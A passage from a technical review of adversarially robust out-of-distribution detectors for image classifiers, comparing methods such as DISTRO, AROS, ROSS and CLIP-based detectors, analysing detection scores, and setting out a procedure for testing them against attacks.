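DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to estimate the clean image in a single step. The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's small changes, and the denoiser is meant to remove both. ProoD's classifier labels this estimate, while the certified detector takes the original image as input. DISTRO combines the two outputs with ProoD's formula.

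On CIFAR-10, Franco and colleagues measured 95.5% clean accuracy and robust accuracies of 73.3% at 2/255 and 27.1% at 8/255. They scaled the noise to the attack budget. At 8/255, their formula gives a standard deviation of 1.74, larger than the entire 0-to-1 range of pixel values, so the clean accuracy presumably comes from a much lower noise level. A deployed system can't set its noise level according to whether it is being attacked.

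Random noise also makes gradients unreliable, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. To test classification, they ran AutoAttack in its standard mode and its mode for randomised defences, and kept the lower result. To attack detection, they used settings that Meinke and colleagues had designed for networks without randomness. DISTRO's average AUROC of 83.2% under attack, compared with 64.2% for ProoD, may therefore be too high. When they retrained the methods with the same classifier architecture, DISTRO's gain shrank to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100.

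DISTRO keeps ProoD's ℓ∞ guarantee almost unchanged. The second guarantee that Franco and colleagues offer, for ℓ2 changes, is less convincing. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which averages its output over many noisy copies of an image. If the average confidence *p* is above 1/2, then for any change shorter than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) the confidence is at most

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

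where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At *p* = 0.6 the limit is 80%, but at 0.7 the formula gives 112%, which rules nothing out.

At 1/2 or below there is no limit, and Franco and colleagues score those images 0. That is the most favourable score an OOD image can get, even though an attacker might raise its confidence a great deal. DISTRO's "guaranteed" ℓ2 AUROC of 89.0% is therefore not a lower bound on its worst-case AUROC.

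### AROS and stable features

AROS needs no outlier set. Its training has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on attacked in-distribution images, then remove its last layer to obtain features, much as in ATD.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, and draw artificial outlier features from the regions where its density is very low.
3. Pass real and artificial features through a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a layer in which a state *z* starts at the features and moves according to d*z*/d*t* = *h*(*z*), with *h* learned.
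4. Train a final layer to tell the two groups apart. Its weights are orthogonal, which is meant to keep the groups' resting points far from each other.

The ODE layer should provide the robustness. A point where *h*(*z*) = 0 is an equilibrium, and it is asymptotically stable if every state that starts close enough stays near it and converges to it. For example, the equation d*z*/d*t* = *z* − *z*³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. If familiar images belong at 1 and outliers at −1, an attack that moves a horse's feature from 0.8 to 0.6 has no lasting effect, because both states drift to 1, but one that moves it to −0.1 succeeds, because that state drifts to −1.

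For an ODE in many dimensions, an equilibrium is stable if all the eigenvalues of the derivative matrix of *h* have negative real parts. This holds when each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Mirzaei and Mathis add terms to the loss to push the matrix towards this form. But in their printed formula, the sign of one term would reward positive diagonal entries. This is presumably a misprint, and anyone reimplementing AROS should check it against the code. The terms also only encourage stability and provide no proven bound on the pixel changes the detector can withstand, so AROS has no guarantee comparable to ProoD's.

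AROS has the best measured results of any method here. When both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images were attacked at 8/255, its AUROC was 80.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under a variant called Adaptive AutoAttack. ATD scored 34.8% under that variant, close to its result in the HALO benchmark. Under PGD, AROS's FPR95 rose only from 39.3% to 45.2%, whereas ATD's reached 86.2%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, AROS's AUROC was 74.3% without an attack and 65.2% under the strongest one. On ImageNet, with textures as the OOD images and a budget of 4/255, the corresponding scores were 78.3% and 69.2%.

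The ablation is a reason for caution about AROS's measured robustness. Without the stability terms, AUROC under PGD was 17.6%, so nearly all the robustness comes from the ODE layer. With those terms but an ordinary classifier's features, AROS still scored 56.7% under attack, compared with 2.9% for ATD with ordinary features. Small pixel changes can move ordinary features far enough to cross from one equilibrium's region to the other's, so either the layer tolerates remarkably large feature changes or PGD doesn't follow gradients through it well. The small further drop under AutoAttack, which normally includes the gradient-free Square Attack, counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

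Some of the comparison figures also look wrong. ALOE and ATD have exactly the same AUROCs on LSUN and iSUN, with and without an attack, whether the training data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. An independent attack on AROS would be more informative than further comparisons with these baselines.

AROS only outputs a decision on whether to accept the image. The adversarially trained classifier from the first step could supply robust labels, but the main results do not include its accuracy.

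### ROSS and unstable scores

ROSS works with a network that someone has already trained. It makes 25 noisy copies of the image, computes an ordinary detection score for each, and takes the median. It also computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from that median, on the theory that scores fluctuate more around unfamiliar images. With *m* for the median, the final score is

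$$\min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0, m - S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\text{MAD}}\right),$$

where *S*₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed and λ = 0.05. Suppose *S*₉₅ is 0.6. An image with a median of 0.8 and a MAD of 0.02 gets 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.3, while one with the same median and a MAD of 0.1 gets only 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps that score however steady it is.

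Stoica and colleagues attacked the in-distribution images and the OOD images separately. At 8/255, the plain confidence score of a CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 27.9% when the in-distribution images were attacked and 3.8% when the OOD images were attacked. ROSS raised these to 52.3% and 52.7%. Its best version, which uses a score based on the distance to the class boundaries, reached about 59% against both attacks, and 81% at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, every version was below chance at 8/255.

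Adding more noise makes detection more robust to attacks but less accurate without them. With the GEN score, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowered the clean AUROC from 91.2% to 84.7%. The same change raised the AUROC from 18.9% to 54.3% when the OOD images were attacked at 8/255.

The theory that scores fluctuate more for unfamiliar images holds only on some datasets. Used alone with GEN, the MAD had an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, where unfamiliar images had steadier scores. On those two datasets, ROSS beat the median by no more than 0.1 points, so most of its benefit there must come from averaging out the noise.

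The attacks in the main tests followed the gradient of the original score and ignored the noise and the MAD. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at ROSS itself, averaging gradients over the noise, and found them about 3 points weaker. That test used five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence about stronger adapted attacks. They recommend ROSS as a first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained methods may still be better against strong attacks. ROSS adds about 20% to the time per image on a graphics card, but it does not change the classifier, so attacks that change the predicted label work as well as before.

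### Detectors built on vision-language models

A designer can also build the detector from an existing model trained on a far larger collection of images. The usual choice is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to place an image and its description close together in a shared space. As *NegRefine* (2025) explains, CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "This is a dog" and choosing the closest. A detector computes a score from the image's similarity to these phrases and rejects the image if the score is too low.

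CLIP's broad pretraining does not by itself make a detector robust to attack. Mirzaei and Mathis tested CATEX, a CLIP-based detector with no adversarial training. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 88.3% to 0.8% when they attacked images from both datasets. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and photographs of plants and animals as the OOD images, it fell from 97.9% to 2.0%. RODEO combines CLIP with adversarial training and generated outliers, and its AUROC on the CIFAR task fell from 75.6% to 37.8%, about the same as ATD.

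Making CLIP itself robust tends to reduce its performance on other images. According to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), earlier attempts briefly trained a finished CLIP model on adversarial ImageNet images, which badly damaged its performance on unaltered ones. The paper's alternative, ΔCLIP, uses adversarial training from the start of pre-training and keeps most of CLIP's ability to classify images without task-specific training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most tests on naturally difficult images, so a detector built on them could lose some of the broad knowledge that made CLIP attractive.

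Other recent detectors, such as *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), use vision-language models to recognise attacked images instead of unfamiliar ones. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares images with several text prompts and needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the classifier. Its prompts separated clean from attacked images well for most attacks, but worked least well against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that alters the label. This kind of detector suits a system that is allowed to reject an attacked image of a horse, but it doesn't recover the label "horse". An attacker who knows about the detector can also take CLIP's response into account when designing the attack.

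## Choosing the detection score and testing the result

RATIO, ALOE and HALO shape all of a network's outputs, but a detector must reduce those outputs to one number, the detection score, before applying a threshold. The choice of score can change the worst-case AUROC by tens of points without retraining. It also determines which attack is a fair test, because an attack aimed at a different score may barely affect the detector.

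### Four scores from the same logits

The four common scores are all computed from the logits *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>K</sub>, and for each score a higher value means a more familiar image. The table shows the scores for three images, using a classifier with ten classes. The horse has its usual logits of 6, 3, 2 and seven zeros. Image A has a logit of 5 for every class, and image B has −5 for two classes and −20 for the other eight.

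| Score | Formula | Horse | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (confidence) | max *p*<sub>k</sub> | 92% | 10% | 50% |
| Cross-entropy to uniform | −(1/*K*) Σ log *p*<sub>k</sub> | 4.98 | 2.30 | 12.69 |
| Maximum logit | max *f*<sub>k</sub> | 6 | 5 | −5 |
| Log-sum-exp | log Σ exp(*f*<sub>k</sub>) | 6.08 | 7.30 | −4.31 |

If A and B are OOD images, a good score should rank the horse above both, as confidence and the maximum logit do. Log-sum-exp, which is the energy with its sign reversed, ranks A above the horse. Cross-entropy to uniform ranks B far above the horse because it becomes large when some classes are much less likely than others, even if no single class is likely.

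Log-sum-exp and cross-entropy to uniform are closely related. The logarithm of *p*<sub>k</sub> is *f*<sub>k</sub> minus the log-sum-exp, so averaging over the classes gives

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k.$$

The two scores therefore rank images identically if the average logit is the same for every image. Whether it is depends on the training.

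### Matching the score to the training

*Robust Classification Combined with Robust out-of-Distribution Detection* (Megyeri, Hegedüs and Jelasity, 2021) tests how the training loss, attack and detection score interact. *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (Megyeri, 2023) extends the study with more networks, ℓ2 attacks and a test of RATIO.

They compared three ways of training. The baseline is adversarial training without outliers. The other two add attacked outliers. One trains the network to give every class equal probability on these outliers, as in RATIO and ALOE. The other uses a loss based on log-sum-exp, where the network has an extra output with its logit fixed at zero, and training pushes outliers towards that output. The loss on an outlier is log(1 + Σ exp(*f*<sub>k</sub>)), which falls as all the class logits become more negative. Unlike the loss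 for equal probabilities, it doesn't require the class logits to be similar.

Each trained network was tested with all 16 combinations of four detection scores and four attacks, each attack targeting one of the scores. The CIFAR-10 networks were DenseNets with 16 to 52 layers, and the attacks used 20 PGD steps, ten restarts and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The next table gives results for the 16-layer network with tiny images as outliers and both groups of test images attacked. Each figure is the lowest AUROC, in per cent, that any of the four attacks produced.

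| Training on outliers | Log-sum-exp | Maximum logit | Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 41 | 34 | 39 |
| Equal probabilities | 61 | 60 | 57 | 61 |
| Log-sum-exp loss | 56 | 57 | 32 | 38 |

Megyeri advises detecting with the score used in training, because training made that score robust. The table largely supports this. A network trained with the log-sum-exp loss has an AUROC of 56% with the log-sum-exp score but only 32% with confidence, which is slightly worse than training without outliers. The maximum logit is a small exception to the rule, scoring one point higher than log-sum-exp in that row. Confidence, the most widely used score, is the worst choice in every row.

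Log-sum-exp and cross-entropy to uniform give the same results in the top two rows, and the formula above suggests why. The losses in those rows depend only on differences between logits, so they don't push the average logit up or down, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks it towards zero. The log-sum-exp loss does change the average logit, and the two scores then give different results.

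The clearest failure in the thesis is on MNIST, where the outliers were blurred noise and the budget was 0.3. A network trained with the log-sum-exp loss had an AUROC that rounded to 100% when log-sum-exp was also the detection score, even with both groups attacked. With cross-entropy to uniform as the score, the same network's AUROC was 21% on unaltered images and 5% with both groups attacked. The confidence score still reached 99% on unaltered images, so the OOD images probably had logits like those of image B, very low but also very unequal. A designer who looked only at the 21% might discard a network that detects these outliers well with log-sum-exp.

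RATIO has a milder mismatch, because Augustin and colleagues trained towards equal probabilities but used confidence for detection. Megyeri attacked their two CIFAR-10 networks, using ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for in-distribution images and 1.0 for OOD images. Replacing confidence with cross-entropy to uniform raised the worst-case AUROC from 68.6% to 72.7% for the network with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.25, and from 70.8% to 75.2% for the one with ε<sub>in</sub> = 0.5. On unaltered images, it lowered the AUROC from 95.0% to about 94%. The change requires no training, so it is worth making if attacks are likely.

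HALO also trains towards equal probabilities, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried seven detection scores with it. The energy score had an average AUROC of 91.1% on unaltered images and 62.7% with both groups attacked, compared with 89.9% and 61.8% for confidence. GEN, their default, performed almost identically to energy. A score based on relative Mahalanobis distance reached only 83.2% and 59.6%, although its inventors had reported better results than the baseline on ordinary networks. A score that works well on an ordinary network may therefore work poorly on an adversarially trained one.

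### Matching the attack to the score

The other rule in the thesis is to attack the score that the detector uses. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the network trained with the log-sum-exp loss was tested with log-sum-exp as the detection score. Its AUROC was 82% when the attack targeted confidence and 56% when the attack targeted log-sum-exp. The network and the test images were the same, so the 26-point difference is due only to the first attack targeting the wrong score.

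An even larger difference appeared in a network with a trainable extra class for outliers. The raw logit of the extra class, used as a detection score, had an AUROC of 57.6% on unaltered images. An attack on the cross-entropy to uniform appeared to raise this to 82.4%, while an attack on the logit itself lowered it to 22.2%. The probability of the extra class, which is the score used in training, was a much better choice and still had an AUROC of 56.3% under its strongest attack.

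The RATIO networks also gave one exception to this rule. When their detection score was cross-entropy to uniform, attacking log-sum-exp was stronger than attacking the detection score itself, but by less than 0.1 points. Trying several attack targets and keeping the worst result takes little extra work and covers such cases.

### What the outliers did for robust accuracy

The same experiments add to the evidence that training on attacked outliers can improve classification. On CIFAR-10, Megyeri found that it gave clearly higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training and about the same clean accuracy. Tiny images with equal class probabilities as the target worked best, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and with every architecture he tested. The outliers gave no consistent gain on MNIST, where robust accuracy was 92.4% without them and between 91.4% and 92.8% with them.

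RATIO's larger attack budget for outliers is not necessary for a gain, because these experiments found one with equal budgets. The extra data could still be a cause, since the networks trained with outliers used 100 images per step and the baseline used 50. The tests also used PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

The thesis also compares equal probabilities with a trainable extra class, which Sehwag and colleagues had not done. Worst-case AUROC was similar, but robust accuracy was clearly higher with equal probabilities. This favours the simpler design, without an extra output, for someone who needs both detection and robustness.

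### Which images the attacker alters

An attack result also depends on which images the attacker is allowed to change. Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD images scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image. The in-distribution image has the higher score in eight of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

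Now let an attacker raise every OOD score by 0.2 or lower every in-distribution score by 0.2. A tie counts as half a pair.

| Images attacked | In-distribution scores | OOD scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| OOD | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 6.5 of 9 | 0.72 |
| In-distribution | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.5 of 9 | 0.72 |
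| Both | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 4.5 of 9 | 0.50 |

Attacking only the in-distribution images or only the out-of-distribution images leaves a useful detector, while attacking both reduces it to chance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that doing so effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Real detectors can also be far weaker against one of these attacks than the other, as ATOM was when the attacker altered in-distribution images. An AUROC "under attack at 8/255" means little unless the reader knows which images were attacked.

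Meinke and colleagues deliberately attack only OOD images, partly because they doubt that every altered in-distribution image is still in-distribution. An image may remain in-distribution after a change that resembles camera noise, but other changes can make it highly atypical, and rejecting it is then arguably correct. In joint training, however, an attacked image of a horse should still be classified as a horse and accepted by the detector.

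### When "robust" means the opposite

That disagreement can reverse the meaning of a result. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which add a score to a finished classifier without retraining it. They attacked in-distribution test images to change the predicted label, then measured how well each detector separated the attacked images from the unaltered ones. In this test, a detector counts as robust if it rejects an attacked image of a horse. The test included no images from outside the classifier's classes, and the attack was not designed to fool the detector.

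The next table gives AUROCs in per cent for four of the detectors. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18 attacked by PGD at 8/255, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50 attacked at 4/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.62 | 86.85 | 4.08 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 39.61 | 84.71 | 0.12 | 63.79 |
| Distance to *k*-th nearest neighbour | 69.18 | 85.84 | 55.74 | 58.09 |
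| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 99.95 | 49.18 |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate, though they say two based on the Mahalanobis distance partly succeed. The energy score's 0.12% means that nearly every attacked image looked more familiar than a typical unaltered one. PGD keeps raising the model's confidence in the wrong class after the label has changed, so it produces very confident mistakes. DeepFool stops near the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low, so its images are easier to detect.

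For a jointly trained classifier, the best possible result on this test would be about 50%, because attacked horses should get similar detection scores to unaltered ones. The Mahalanobis detector's 99.95% would then be a serious failure, because with a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered images, it would reject almost every attacked one, including those the classifier had labelled correctly. In the SaGD paper, Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating attacked images as OOD in this way.

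The definition that Lorenz and colleagues start from doesn't fit their test well either. Under this definition, a permitted change keeps an in-distribution image in-distribution and an OOD image OOD. They add the condition that an attack shifts the classifier's attention, as measured by Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most influence the predicted class. But DeepFool left many of these maps almost unchanged, so a shift of attention is not a reliable sign of an attack.

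More recent detectors use the same kind of test. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy, closeness to a class boundary and the stability of the prediction when the image is flipped or cropped. Averaged over ten attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it had the highest AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks, between 62.1% and 72.0%. None of the attacks targeted the detector, and Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore is not robust to one that does. The ranking is useful when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but the results can't be compared with HALO's or ATD's.

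### A test procedure

The network, loss weights and detection score should be chosen on separate validation data before testing begins. The tests below start with the measurements that take the least compute, so a network that fails early needs no further testing.

1. **Clean accuracy.** Label every in-distribution test image, without a rejection threshold, and compare the result with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The sign of a false result is an accuracy that leaves out rejected images. A system that accepts 80 of 100 images and labels 76 of them correctly has not reached 95%.

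2. **Robust accuracy.** Run AutoAttack at the training budget, then at larger budgets. If Square Attack breaks many images that PGD could not, the network is masking its gradients, as some TRADES networks do. Accuracy that stays high at absurd budgets is another warning. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a CIFAR-10 accuracy above 10% means that the attack is failing.

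3. **Clean AUROC on near and far OOD sets.** Stoica and colleagues call OOD images near if they look similar to the training data but have a different meaning, and far if they differ in both respects. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. Report each set separately. An almost perfect score on a near set suggests that the outliers share its classes or its source, and a good average may come mostly from noise and digits.

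4. **Attacks on OOD images.** Raise the detection score itself within the budget. Suspect the attack if the AUROC rises, or if it stays above chance when the attacker can change everything. Botschen and colleagues still measured an AUROC above chance at a budget of 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker replace a house number with a real photograph of a horse, so their attack must have missed many successful changes.

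5. **Attacks on in-distribution images.** Lower the detection score, whatever happens to the label. The common false result comes from reusing the attack on the label, which may leave the image looking familiar or even make it look more so. OSAD's reputation for robust detection rested on such a test.

6. **Attacks on both groups.** Use the same two attacks together. With perfect attacks, this AUROC can't be higher than the result for either group alone. If it is, at least one of the attacks is too weak or the evaluation code has an error.

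7. **Stronger and transferred attacks.** Increase the number of steps and restarts, run a gradient-free attack on the detection score, and try images altered to fool another network. An AUROC that keeps falling as steps increase is not yet a worst case. HALO's average with both groups attacked went from 63.06% with five steps to 61.81% with 40 and 61.75% with 120, so longer PGD attacks had little left to gain. A plateau can also come from masked gradients, however, and the sign of that is a transferred or gradient-free attack that does better than PGD.

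8. **A fixed threshold.** Choose it on held-out, unaltered in-distribution images, for example so that it accepts 95% of them, and leave it unchanged for every attack. Report how many images of each group it accepts before and after the attacks. The result is false if someone has recalculated the threshold after an attack or chosen it with the help of the OOD test images.

Published results most often fail at steps 4 to 7. Meinke and colleagues broke ACET and ATOM with attacks better adapted to those defences. FGSM alone is no substitute for such attacks. When Lorenz and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, its confidence score had an AUROC of 70.45% under FGSM and 4.08% under PGD. They recommend dropping FGSM and testing on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. They treat attacks adapted to the detector as an optional last stage, but this stage should be required for any system that someone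 may deliberately attack.

Results by class can reveal weaknesses that the third step misses. With both groups attacked, Megyeri's 52-layer network, trained on tiny images, had a worst-case AUROC of 73% on house numbers showing a 1 but 57% on those showing a 4 or a 7. Different types of noise are also worth testing separately. The same network scored 98% on uniform noise and 54% on blurred noise, while training on blurred noise instead of tiny images gave 25% on uniform noise and 99% on blurred noise.

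The same drop in AUROC can lead to different errors depending on the threshold, so the last step needs more care than the AUROC. In the example with six images, thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 both accept all three in-distribution images and one OOD image before the attacks. After both attacks, the 0.55 threshold accepts two in-distribution images and one OOD image, while the 0.45 threshold accepts two of each.

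FPR95 sometimes relies on a threshold that a designer couldn't use in practice. Gursoy and Mansard use the swapped version, which sets the threshold on the OOD images, but a designer can't do this without knowing which OOD images the deployed system will receive. For deployment, they recommend setting the 95% threshold on held-out in-distribution images.

Robust accuracy and the acceptance rate under attack don't show how often the system both accepts an attacked image of a horse and labels it correctly. If the classifier labels 50% of attacked images correctly and the detector accepts 60%, the share that gets both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Evaluators can measure this share by attacking each image twice, once to change its label and once to make the detector reject it, and counting a success only if the system accepts the image with the correct label both times.
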